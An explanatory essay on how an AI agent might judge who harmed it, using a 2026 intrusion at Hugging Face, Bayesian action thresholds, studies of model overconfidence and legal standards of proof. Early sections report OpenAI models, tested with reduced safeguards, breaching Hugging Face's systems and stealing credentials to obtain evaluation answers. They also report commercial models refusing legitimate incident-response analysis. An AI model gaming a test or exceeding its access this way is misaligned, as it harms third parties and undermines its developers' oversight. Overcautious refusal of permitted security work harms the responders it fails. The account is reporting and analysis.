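# How an AI agent should act when it is unsure who harmed it

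## What does it mean to be unsure who did the harm?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, spending money, editing files and running other software. Agents work among people and other agents, and they sometimes encounter harm, such as a missing file, a lost payment or an intruder in a system they look after. Often the agent cannot tell who caused the harm, whether anyone meant it, or whether there was an attack at all. Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible. An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share, is a useful first example because the victim had to respond before it knew who the culprit was, and the culprit then came forward.

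On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent ran the attack from beginning to end. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. Even so, it closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials (the passwords and access keys that its services use), hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement.

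Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had caused the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models on an internal evaluation with their safeguards deliberately reduced, and that they had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution.

OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies linked their investigations. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody yet had reason to link with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at a third company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already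 replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. According to OpenAI, this made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same outside account and a hostname (the network name of a machine) that belonged to OpenAI.

On 17 July, OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, was asking whether it was a victim, by its own account in good faith. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI that day whether it was responsible, the honest answer would probably have been no. Hugging Face's own guesses were also wrong. Its disclosure mentions two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In fact, a developer was running its own models, one of them unreleased, so a victim that suspected only the two listed possibilities would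 have missed what actually happened.

### Machine, operator, responsible party

"Who did it?" can mean several things. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin distinguishes the machine the activity came from, the person who started it, and the party ultimately to blame. He imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken control of it. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site, though neither man talked about hacking.

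Technical forensics can lead investigators from San Francisco to Arkansas and, with luck, to Greece. It cannot by itself establish whether George was typing or someone else had stolen his login. Nor can it settle whether to blame the crime group, Russia, China or Greece. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for any of them, and that without an agreed convention the choice depends on policy and politics. A finding at one level may offer clues to the next (a keyboard's language setting narrows the list of suspects a little), but it does not supply the answer.

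Lin's essay describes the perpetrator as a human being at a keyboard. The journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* says only that the perpetrator is "often a human being", which leaves room for AI agents. Attribution then means identifying which machine or account caused the harm, which person or other agent was directing it, and on whose behalf.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that in the Hugging Face case the agent launched its main attack from a machine running code for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Early news reports placed the agent inside Modal's own systems, and Hugging Face had to amend its account to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact. The machine pointed to a bystander, the operator was a collection of AI agents with no human at the keyboard, and the organisation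 running them was OpenAI.

How much a victim needs to know about who harmed it depends on what it wants to do. To block hostile traffic, it needs only the machine's address. To ask for the activity to stop, it needs to identify someone who controls the operator, and to claim compensation, it needs to identify the responsible party. An agent that traces an attack to a machine and retaliates against that machine may well harm Karen.

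Within five days, OpenAI's announcement had settled who did it, but who was to blame was still unresolved months later. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes the complaint: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The complaint cites a California law, AB 316, which stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and Hugging Face is not a party to it. On 2 November Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

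Lin discusses an older version of the same excuse. If a country's warship fires on another country's vessel, the warship's government may say that the captain went rogue, but it then has to show this, for instance by prosecuting the captain or opening its records. The Californian law, as the complaint describes it, is stricter because it doesn't allow the excuse at all.

The response can depend entirely on this level of attribution. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked his readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model. The damage to Hugging Face would be identical, but he judged that the intrusion would be an international crisis.

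### Whether anyone meant it

We can know who did something without knowing whether they meant to. In Lin's example, Bill finds that a spreadsheet of staff salaries is missing from his computer. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before, but Susan says she did nothing to the file. She may be lying, or she may have forgotten. Someone may have tricked her into deleting it, or gained access by pretending to be her. The network records would look the same in every case. For Lin, attribution therefore requires distinguishing malice from accident and, if there was malice, distinguishing the person who really initiated the act from someone who only appears to have done so.

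As soon as OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents' intent is harder to judge than the company's. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Forlini reports that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it used a mode that only simulates the result. That is decent evidence against sabotage but no evidence against theft, because a careful thief also avoids breaking things, and the agent was after the answers to its test.

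OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies their developers did not want. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) mentions that some security researchers preferred the plainer explanation that people had set up the test environment badly.

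These accounts are compatible. The agents were trying to get the answers, their developer did not want them to get the answers that way, and someone may have been careless about containing them. Lin describes a human counterpart, a subordinate in a loosely run organisation who does what he believes his leader wants and goes too far. Lin says responsibility then spreads unclearly among the people involved. Whether the harm was deliberate may have a different answer for the agent than for the company that runs it.

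Delangue's demands fitted his reading of OpenAI's intent. He asked for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build defences. As TechSpot notes, he emphasised shared data and resources rather than liability or penalties.

### Three errors

A victim can be wrong about an attack in more than one way. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who receives a noisy signal about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. A false alarm means perceiving an attack when none occurred, detection failure means missing a real attack, and misidentification means attributing a real attack to the wrong attacker. The paper gives real cases of each.

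- **False alarm.** Before the 2018 US midterm elections the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure.** Stuxnet, a computer worm, made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage from within, and it was European researchers who eventually found the worm.
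- **Misidentification.** In 1998 intruders were taking data from US military computers by way of Abu Dhabi, while the United States was preparing for possible action in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the US went so far as to send a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. The Iranians who suspected a saboteur at home were closer to misidentifying the attacker than to missing the attack. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a worm that the US Defense Department suspected Russia of installing in 2008 and that came from a soldier's USB drive. The article says this was "perhaps" a false alarm.

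Hugging Face made none of these errors about the intrusion itself. It detected a real attack and left open who was responsible, which is not an error. The closest thing to a false alarm came when its staff tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

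The harm an error does depends on how the victim responds. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender recovers part of its loss if it retaliates against the right attacker, but suffers a further loss if it retaliates against the wrong one. Repairs can help even when the victim has misidentified the attacker. A new lock still keeps the real burglar out, whereas retaliating against the wrong suspect harms an innocent party and leaves the burglar free. After a false alarm, repairs waste some effort, while retaliation starts a conflict. If the victim fails to detect the harm, it can do neither, and the harm continues.

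### What the harm is to, and what the response is for

Suppose an AI agent, rather than Bill, had been compiling the salary spreadsheet for the employer, who is the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for). If someone deletes the file, the agent's task is disrupted, but the employer hardly suffers if there is a good backup. If an intruder copies the salaries and leaves the file in place, the agent can carry on with its task and may never notice, but the employer has a serious leak. An agent that measures harm by how much its own work is disrupted will overestimate the harm in the first case and miss it in the second.

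Someone who corrupts an agent's memory or tampers with its values might also harm the agent itself. This is a separate injury only if the agent has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Whether any AI system has interests is an open question, but the tampering harms the task and the principal either way.

The responses can be just as ordinary. For example, parcels keep disappearing from the hallway of a block of flats, and one resident suspects the man upstairs.

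She could have her parcels sent to a nearby shop. This is containment, a response that limits or repairs the harm whoever caused it. It works even if there is no thief and the courier has been leaving parcels at the wrong door. She could let down the tyres of the man's bicycle, which is retaliation, a response meant to harm the party she holds responsible. Or she could write to his employer that he steals. If she is mistaken, he can pump up the tyres, but he may not get his job back even if she apologises. The letter is therefore an irreversible response, one whose effects she cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, if it proves mistaken. Her action threshold is how sure she should be before she acts against him. It matters a great deal for the letter, somewhat for the tyres and hardly at all for the shop.

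Whether an act is retaliation does not determine whether it can be reversed. He can reverse his retaliation with the tyres, but wiping an infected computer is containment that cannot be reversed if the computer held the only trace of the intruder. Hugging Face's repairs were some of many possible containment measures. They would have worked equally well against a criminal, a foreign state or a test that had gone wrong, and the company did not have to undo any of them on 21 July. Its report to law enforcement is harder to classify because it might lead to punishment but left others to decide whom to punish, if anyone.

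A hasty response can permanently destroy evidence. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from the outside machine used as the launch point, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes. Knocking out that machine would have hurt Modal's customer and might have erased the logs. OpenAI faced a similar choice over the files its agents had left in the account at the third company. Its staff removed the files but also preserved them, and found the Hugging Face credentials among them.

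## How sure should an agent be before it acts against a suspect?

A resident whose parcels keep disappearing may be only partly sure that the man upstairs takes them, but she must either write to his employer or not. Doctors have the same problem when they suspect a disease and must decide whether to treat it. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes their usual solution, a threshold probability of disease above which the expected benefits of treatment outweigh its expected harms. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two such thresholds, one for ordering a test and one for treating without testing. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to act against a suspect.

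### The threshold

Suppose that acting against a guilty party gains B, that acting against an innocent one costs C, and that doing nothing counts as zero. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, the average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Acting beats doing nothing only when this is above zero. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken response does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should be more than 50% sure it has the right suspect before it acts. If a mistaken response does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should be more than 75% sure.

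Suppose an AI agent runs a firm's data pipeline, the programs that collect, clean and store its records. It finds that some records have been deleted, and it suspects a supplier's AI agent that has access to the pipeline. It could publicly accuse the supplier and cut it off for good. If the supplier is guilty, this does 2 units of good, including any deterrence of other attackers. If the supplier is innocent, it does 18 units of harm, because the supplier loses customers and the firm loses a good supplier and may lose a lawsuit. The threshold is therefore 18/(18 + 2), or 0.9.

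The 18 includes both the firm's losses, say 6, and the supplier's, say 12. An agent that counted only the firm's losses would use a threshold of 6/8, or 0.75, and would accept a one in four chance that the supplier was innocent instead of one in ten.

### From a log entry to a probability

Before it looks at the logs, the agent assigns prior probabilities (priors) of 0.5 to the supplier's agent, 0.2 to an insider at the firm, and 0.3 to an accident or an unknown party. It then finds the supplier's credentials in the log for the hour of the deletion.

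If the supplier's agent did it, the probability that the credentials would appear is 0.7, since the agent might have got in another way. Under either of the other explanations, the probability is 0.3, since the supplier's software sometimes logs in at that hour on ordinary business. These probabilities are called likelihoods. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, each explanation's new probability is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products, which is 0.50 here.

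| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Insider | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Accident or unknown party | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

At a 0.70 probability of guilt, accusing the supplier has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 18 = −4. In ten such cases the firm would gain 14 from accusing seven guilty suppliers and lose 54 from accusing three innocent ones.

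The supplier is nearly six times as likely as the insider, and more likely than all the other explanations together, but it is still far below the threshold. Whether the agent should accuse the supplier depends on the total probability that the supplier is innocent, not on how it ranks against the other suspects. That probability is 0.30, and the agent can accept at most 0.10.

The agent can use odds to work out how much more evidence it needs. The supplier started at even odds, and the log entry has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the odds of guilt are now 2.3 to 1. To reach a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the agent needs further evidence that is nearly four times as probable if the supplier is guilty as if it is not. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the log entry would raise the probability only to 0.84. A copy of the same log on another server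 would add nothing, because it is not independent of the first. The entry is also weaker evidence if somebody might have planted it, because anyone framing the supplier would make sure the supplier's credentials appeared in the log.

### Someone else, or nobody

Suppose the agent had considered only the two suspects it could name. The supplier's share of the probability would be 0.35 out of 0.41, or 0.85 instead of 0.70. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to 0.93, and the agent would accuse the supplier. With the full list, the same two pieces of evidence raise it to only 0.84, and the agent would not accuse it. The probabilities have to add up to one, so when an explanation is missing from the list, its share goes to the suspects on the list.

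Investigators sometimes fail to consider the right answer, as Hugging Face did when it guessed what had attacked it. They can just as easily forget that there may have been no attacker. Zhang (2026) notes in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* that most alarms that reach security teams are false, so an agent with only an alarm to go on should start by treating "nobody" as the most likely answer.

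The agent cannot really know how probable the log entry would be under an explanation it has not thought of, so the 0.3 in the table is a guess. If the true figure were 0.5, the probability that the supplier is responsible would drop to about 0.63.

Whoever reports the harm may also suspect a culprit. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) tested a way to keep that suspicion from steering the investigation, using 12 industrial software incidents. Several AI agents examined the same evidence by different methods, while a separate agent checked the cause that the human reporter suspected. The group's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 incidents, against 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. Twelve incidents are too few to show that the group method is better. A place in the top three is a reason to investigate a suspect, but it falls far short of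 a 0.9 probability that the suspect is responsible. Finding causes is hard for AI even when the whole record is available. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, reports that frontier models are very poor at identifying the step at which another agent's task went wrong.

### When waiting costs something, and when mistakes last

The threshold so far assumes that doing nothing leads to no further loss. But a guilty supplier that keeps its access may delete more records, causing a further loss D. The threshold then becomes C / (B + C + D), which falls to 0.75 if D is 4 and to 0.6 if D is 10. A 0.70 probability of guilt is enough to act only in the second case.

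In medicine, failing to treat a sick patient can do far more harm than treating a healthy one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm is 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for an unneeded intervention. Treating a sick patient prevents 80 units of harm and treating a healthy one causes 5, so the doctor should intervene when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or about 6%.

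D should include only the losses that the accusation would prevent and a milder step would not. Otherwise, an agent could justify almost any accusation by assuming a large D. If the firm can stop the deletions by suspending the supplier's access while it investigates, D is close to zero and the threshold for the accusation is back near 0.9.

Inaction can do some kinds of harm whoever is guilty. For example, the firm's customers may be impatient for a culprit, and any culprit would satisfy them for a while. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for a similar choice, in which a language model either answers a question or declines, with a fixed penalty for declining when it could have answered. In the terms used here, the threshold is (C − D) / (B + C), where D is the fixed harm from not accusing anyone. If D is 4, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7, which is the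 probability that the supplier is guilty. An agent under pressure to name somebody can therefore reach the point of accusing without any new evidence about who did it.

C depends on how much of the harm from a mistake the firm can undo. Suppose the firm accuses the supplier privately and could later reinstate it with an apology. If that would repair two thirds of the harm to an innocent supplier, C falls from 18 to 6 and the threshold to 0.75. If it would repair eight ninths, C is 2, the threshold is 0.5, and acting at 0.70 is worth 0.8 instead of minus 4. A response with a C of 198 would have a threshold of 0.99. Meeting that threshold instead of 0.9 takes odds of 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and so evidence eleven times as strong. Courts likewise require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages.

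A firm can correct a mistake only if it finds out about it. If it could fully repair a wrongful accusation but would discover the error only half the time, C is 9 and the threshold is still 0.82. Cutting the supplier off for good makes discovery less likely, because the two firms then have little reason to talk.

### When 0.95 means 0.75

An agent is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. Suppose more evidence comes in and the agent now thinks the supplier is 95% likely to be guilty, but it has been right only 75% of the time when this confident. It would calculate the value of an accusation as plus 1, when the actual value is minus 3. In a hundred such cases, it would accuse 25 innocent suppliers when it expected to accuse 5.

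Whether this is a realistic worry depends on the model and the task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. Two of the best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about as well as a human volunteer with internet access, and Opus 4.6 was if anything slightly underconfident. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

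Results for forecasting are mixed. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for football matches. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model it tested was overconfident when predicting dates or yes-or-no outcomes.

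The difficulty of the question explains some of this variation. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 somewhat older models, which on average stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one task, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, knowing only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. When the guess had to be within a year, the models stated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%. On easy questions, they were underconfident.

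Attribution in a real incident is usually at the hard end, with incomplete evidence and no fixed list of answers. Two studies of long, open-ended work are therefore more worrying than the quizzes are reassuring:

- Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents inspect finished software repairs and estimate the chance that each one worked. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% against 27%.
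- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were suitable for the test, its average estimate was 62%, and it settled nine, or about 10%. Of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%, it settled three.

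In the mathematics study, the model did tend to give higher ratings to the conjectures it went on to settle. An investigator with the same habits might well rank the right suspect first but assign that suspect far too high a probability. The choice of problems probably made the overconfidence worse, since a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will keep many that it has overrated. An agent that acts only against suspects it rates above 0.9 selects its cases the same way.

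*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested a task that is closer to judging a suspect than predicting whether a proof or a repair will succeed is. Earlier models had to extract details, such as the name of the attacking group, from 350 real reports on cyberattacks. The models were overconfident and sometimes gave different answers when asked twice, although the answer was usually in the text. Newer models may well do better.

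Training helps explain the overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. This 9-to-1 ratio of penalty to reward equals the 18-to-2 ratio in the deleted-records example, so the model would face the same choice as that agent.

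Telling a model the stakes may not be enough to make it more cautious. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models kept answering almost everything. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold for answering themselves, using the models' stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do act on their confidence, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training can teach them to follow a stated target.

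More capable models do not reliably do better either. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the older GPT-5 (75% against 61%) but declined fewer of the questions it should have declined (62% against 80%). It seems safer to have a separate program compare the probability with the threshold than to have the model do it.

That program would still need a reliable probability. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, a scoring rule of this kind gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it estimates its chance of being right accurately. Kaddour and colleagues tried two ways to improve such estimates. When they told agents to look for faults in a repair instead of confirming that it worked, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. Correcting the estimates against past results removed nearly all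 the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex. But this model's estimates barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones, so the corrected figures would presumably lie near 0.35 and almost never reach 0.9.

A second opinion from another model may not help much. Before any work began, the three models' estimates agreed in 87% of cases on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

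Correcting an agent's estimates also requires a record of past cases in which the culprit was eventually identified, and few firms will have one. Without it, the agent can still allow for error in its estimates. If it puts the probability that a suspect is guilty at 0.95, but thinks the correct figure is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.75, it should use the average, 0.85, and not act against the suspect.

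### Where B and C come from

The main objection to this method is that B and C are guesses, as the 2 and the 18 are here, so the threshold is also a guess, even though it comes from a calculation. An agent or principal that wants to strike back can choose numbers that allow it. Thresholds in medicine have the same problem. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that the ratio of loss to benefit is "typically subjective" and varies between doctors and between patients. Decision curve analysis deals with this by plotting the benefit of a policy over a range of thresholds, so that nobody has to agree on one.

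The agent can do something similar. At 0.70, accusing the supplier is worthwhile only if C is less than about 2.3 times B. Suppose people at the firm put B anywhere from 1 to 4 and C anywhere from 10 to 40. The values most favourable to an accusation give a threshold of 10/14, or 0.71, and the least favourable give 40/41, or 0.98. Their estimates of each number differ by up to a factor of four, but 0.70 is below the threshold for all of them, so the agent should not accuse the supplier.

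The range does not always settle whether to accuse the supplier. If the probability that the supplier was guilty were 0.8, the accusation would be worth making whenever C was less than four times B, and only some of the firm's estimates would meet that condition. The firm would then have to decide how bad it is to ruin an innocent supplier compared with how good it is to punish a guilty one. It can guard against choosing numbers to suit the conclusion it wants by setting B and C for each kind of response before there is a suspect.

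The agent may be able to avoid the argument by choosing a milder response, such as asking the supplier for its own logs. This would take an innocent supplier perhaps an hour, so the threshold for asking is well below 0.70 under almost any plausible values.

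## What proof does the law require before someone is punished or struck back at?

Like the firm that suspects its supplier, courts must either act against someone or let the matter drop, usually without being certain what happened. A standard of proof is the strength of evidence a legal system requires before it finds a fact against someone. American courts use three main standards, and most other English-speaking countries use the lowest and the highest.

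### What each standard protects

In most civil cases, such as a claim over a broken contract or an injury, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that the usual aim is restitution, which means the loser pays enough to put the other side where it would have been without the harm. Once an injury has happened, someone has to bear its cost, and if the court refuses compensation, the victim does. Wrongly awarding compensation therefore does about as much harm as wrongly refusing it, and the standard protects both sides about equally.

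"Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard that American courts apply in some civil cases where the defendant could lose more than money. These include fraud cases, where a finding against the defendant can ruin their reputation, and cases that could strip someone of citizenship. The standard has no fixed numerical threshold.

In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because the defendant may lose their liberty or, in some countries, their life. It must prove both the act and the state of mind that the crime requires, often intent. The network records in the case of Bill's missing spreadsheet would prove neither. Judges disagree about what probability the standard requires. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated it with a probability of 1, while more than two thirds put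 it at 0.95 or less.

### From ten guilty men to 0.91

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan showed how to turn such a preference into a threshold. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out his formula, which is equivalent to the action threshold C / (B + C), where C is the harm of convicting an innocent person and B is the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

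If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/(1 + 10), or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the civil standard.

*Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the number of guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases, so a threshold of 10/11 won't necessarily produce a ratio of ten to one. If 100 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty, the court convicts them all, punishing about five innocent people and freeing no guilty ones. If they are each 85% likely to be guilty, it acquits them all and frees about 85 guilty people. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected mistakes in total, so a higher one leads to more expected mistakes overall but fewer wrongful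 convictions.

Some critics think that criminal courts acquit too many guilty people. Ross discusses the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued from American crime figures that people are much more likely to suffer violence from a repeat offender than to be wrongly convicted. At one point Laudan suggested convicting people when the probability of guilt is above about 0.65. Other scholars have sharply criticised his use of the figures, but Ross objects on other grounds. He thinks that the expected benefits of punishing people should count only after a court has fairly decided whether they deserve it. In his view, a court that convicts someone signals to the community that it can blame that person, so the court should convict only if it fully believes the person is guilty. Ross also thinks the accused need protection because the prosecution usually has far greater resources. A large firm has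 a similar advantage when its AI agent publicly accuses a small supplier.

A case may also rest on several claims, each of which could be wrong. If a claimant must prove two independent claims and each is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is only 49%. The same applies to attribution. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which machine deleted the records. If it is right, it is 95% sure that the supplier controlled that machine, and if that is also true, it is 95% sure that the supplier meant to delete the records. The chance that the supplier deliberately deleted them is then about 86%, which is below a 90% threshold even though each step passes it.

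### How a standard changes behaviour

Kaplan's formula treats the two harms as given. In *Burden of Proof* (2011), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof also depends on how people respond to it. A weaker standard may deter more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear being punished by mistake. Lawyers call this second effect chilling. Kaplow concludes that the factors that determine the best standard are almost entirely different from those behind "more likely than not".

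Suppose the firm can adopt one of three policies for cutting off suppliers after an incident, and all its suppliers know which one it uses.

| Evidence the firm requires | Guilty suppliers cut off | Innocent suppliers cut off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Strong | 40% | 1% | 39 points |

A supplier considering tampering cares about the difference, because that is how much tampering raises its risk of losing the contract. The moderate policy therefore deters best, and the weak one deters less even though it catches more of the guilty. But under the moderate policy, an innocent supplier still has a one in ten chance of losing the contract after an incident. If good suppliers refuse to connect their systems on those terms, the firm may do better with the strong policy.

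The best standard of proof also depends on the effort spent on enforcement and the size of the penalty, and Kaplow (2011) analyses all three together in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*. His *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* extends the question to private decisions such as firing an employee. An agent that sets its threshold separately for each incident will miss the effect on suppliers, who respond to what they expect it to do in general.

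### When a high probability does not seem enough

So far, proof has meant a sufficiently high probability. A well-known puzzle, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, suggests that something is missing. It goes as follows:

1. A thousand people watched a rodeo, and only 499 of them paid.
2. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can tell who paid.
3. The probability that any particular spectator, say John, did not pay is therefore 0.501.
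4. A civil court should find against a defendant whenever the claim is more likely than not.
5. The court should therefore find against John.

By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people think John should not lose on this evidence.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem. In a later version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner has a 0.99 probability of being guilty, well above 10/11, but convicting one picked at random still seems wrong.

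Some scholars reject step 3, arguing that a claimant who brings only a statistic has probably not looked for better evidence, or has left some out, so the court should lower the probability. This makes sense where more evidence ought to exist, but in the prison yard there is none to find. Judith Jarvis Thomson and the team of David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher instead question step 4 by explaining why a high probability may not be enough.

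In Thomson's example, Mrs Smith crashed while avoiding a cab weaving across the road. She could not see its colour, but Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs in town that night. Thomson thinks people hesitate to hold Red Cab liable because this figure has no suitable causal connection to the accident. If a witness said the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. Thomson would call either the testimony or the party "individualized evidence" against the company.

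She argues that a jury relying only on the share of cabs would be right by luck, and that it is unjust to impose liability on someone that way. She doesn't claim that individualized evidence is always more reliable, since a witness may well be wrong more often than a good statistic. Statistics can also be individualized evidence. If an employer's workforce differs greatly in racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

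In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) consider what the court would have believed if the defendant had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose a witness who is 70% reliable says that the bus that did the damage belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If it had been another company's bus, she would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. But if the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses, the court would have blamed it whichever company's bus did the damage, because that figure would have been the same.

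Enoch and colleagues do not think that sensitivity matters to the law for its own sake. If they were choosing a legal system for their children, they would pick one that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence. Their legal argument is that punishment gives people a reason to obey the law only if obeying it makes punishment less likely. If a court will find against John because most spectators didn't pay, he has no reason to buy a ticket.

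A sceptic can accept step 5 and say that our intuitions are wrong. Witnesses misremember and fingerprint examiners make mistakes, so preferring traditional evidence to good statistics may be a bias that leads to more wrong verdicts. Ross emphasises that refusing statistics also hurts victims, because a person injured by a bus may get no compensation. Courts have sometimes relied on statistics. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where nobody could tell which company had made the drug that harmed a patient, the California Supreme Court assigned liability by market share. Some American appeal courts have also upheld convictions that rested only on a DNA match, which experts present as a probability.

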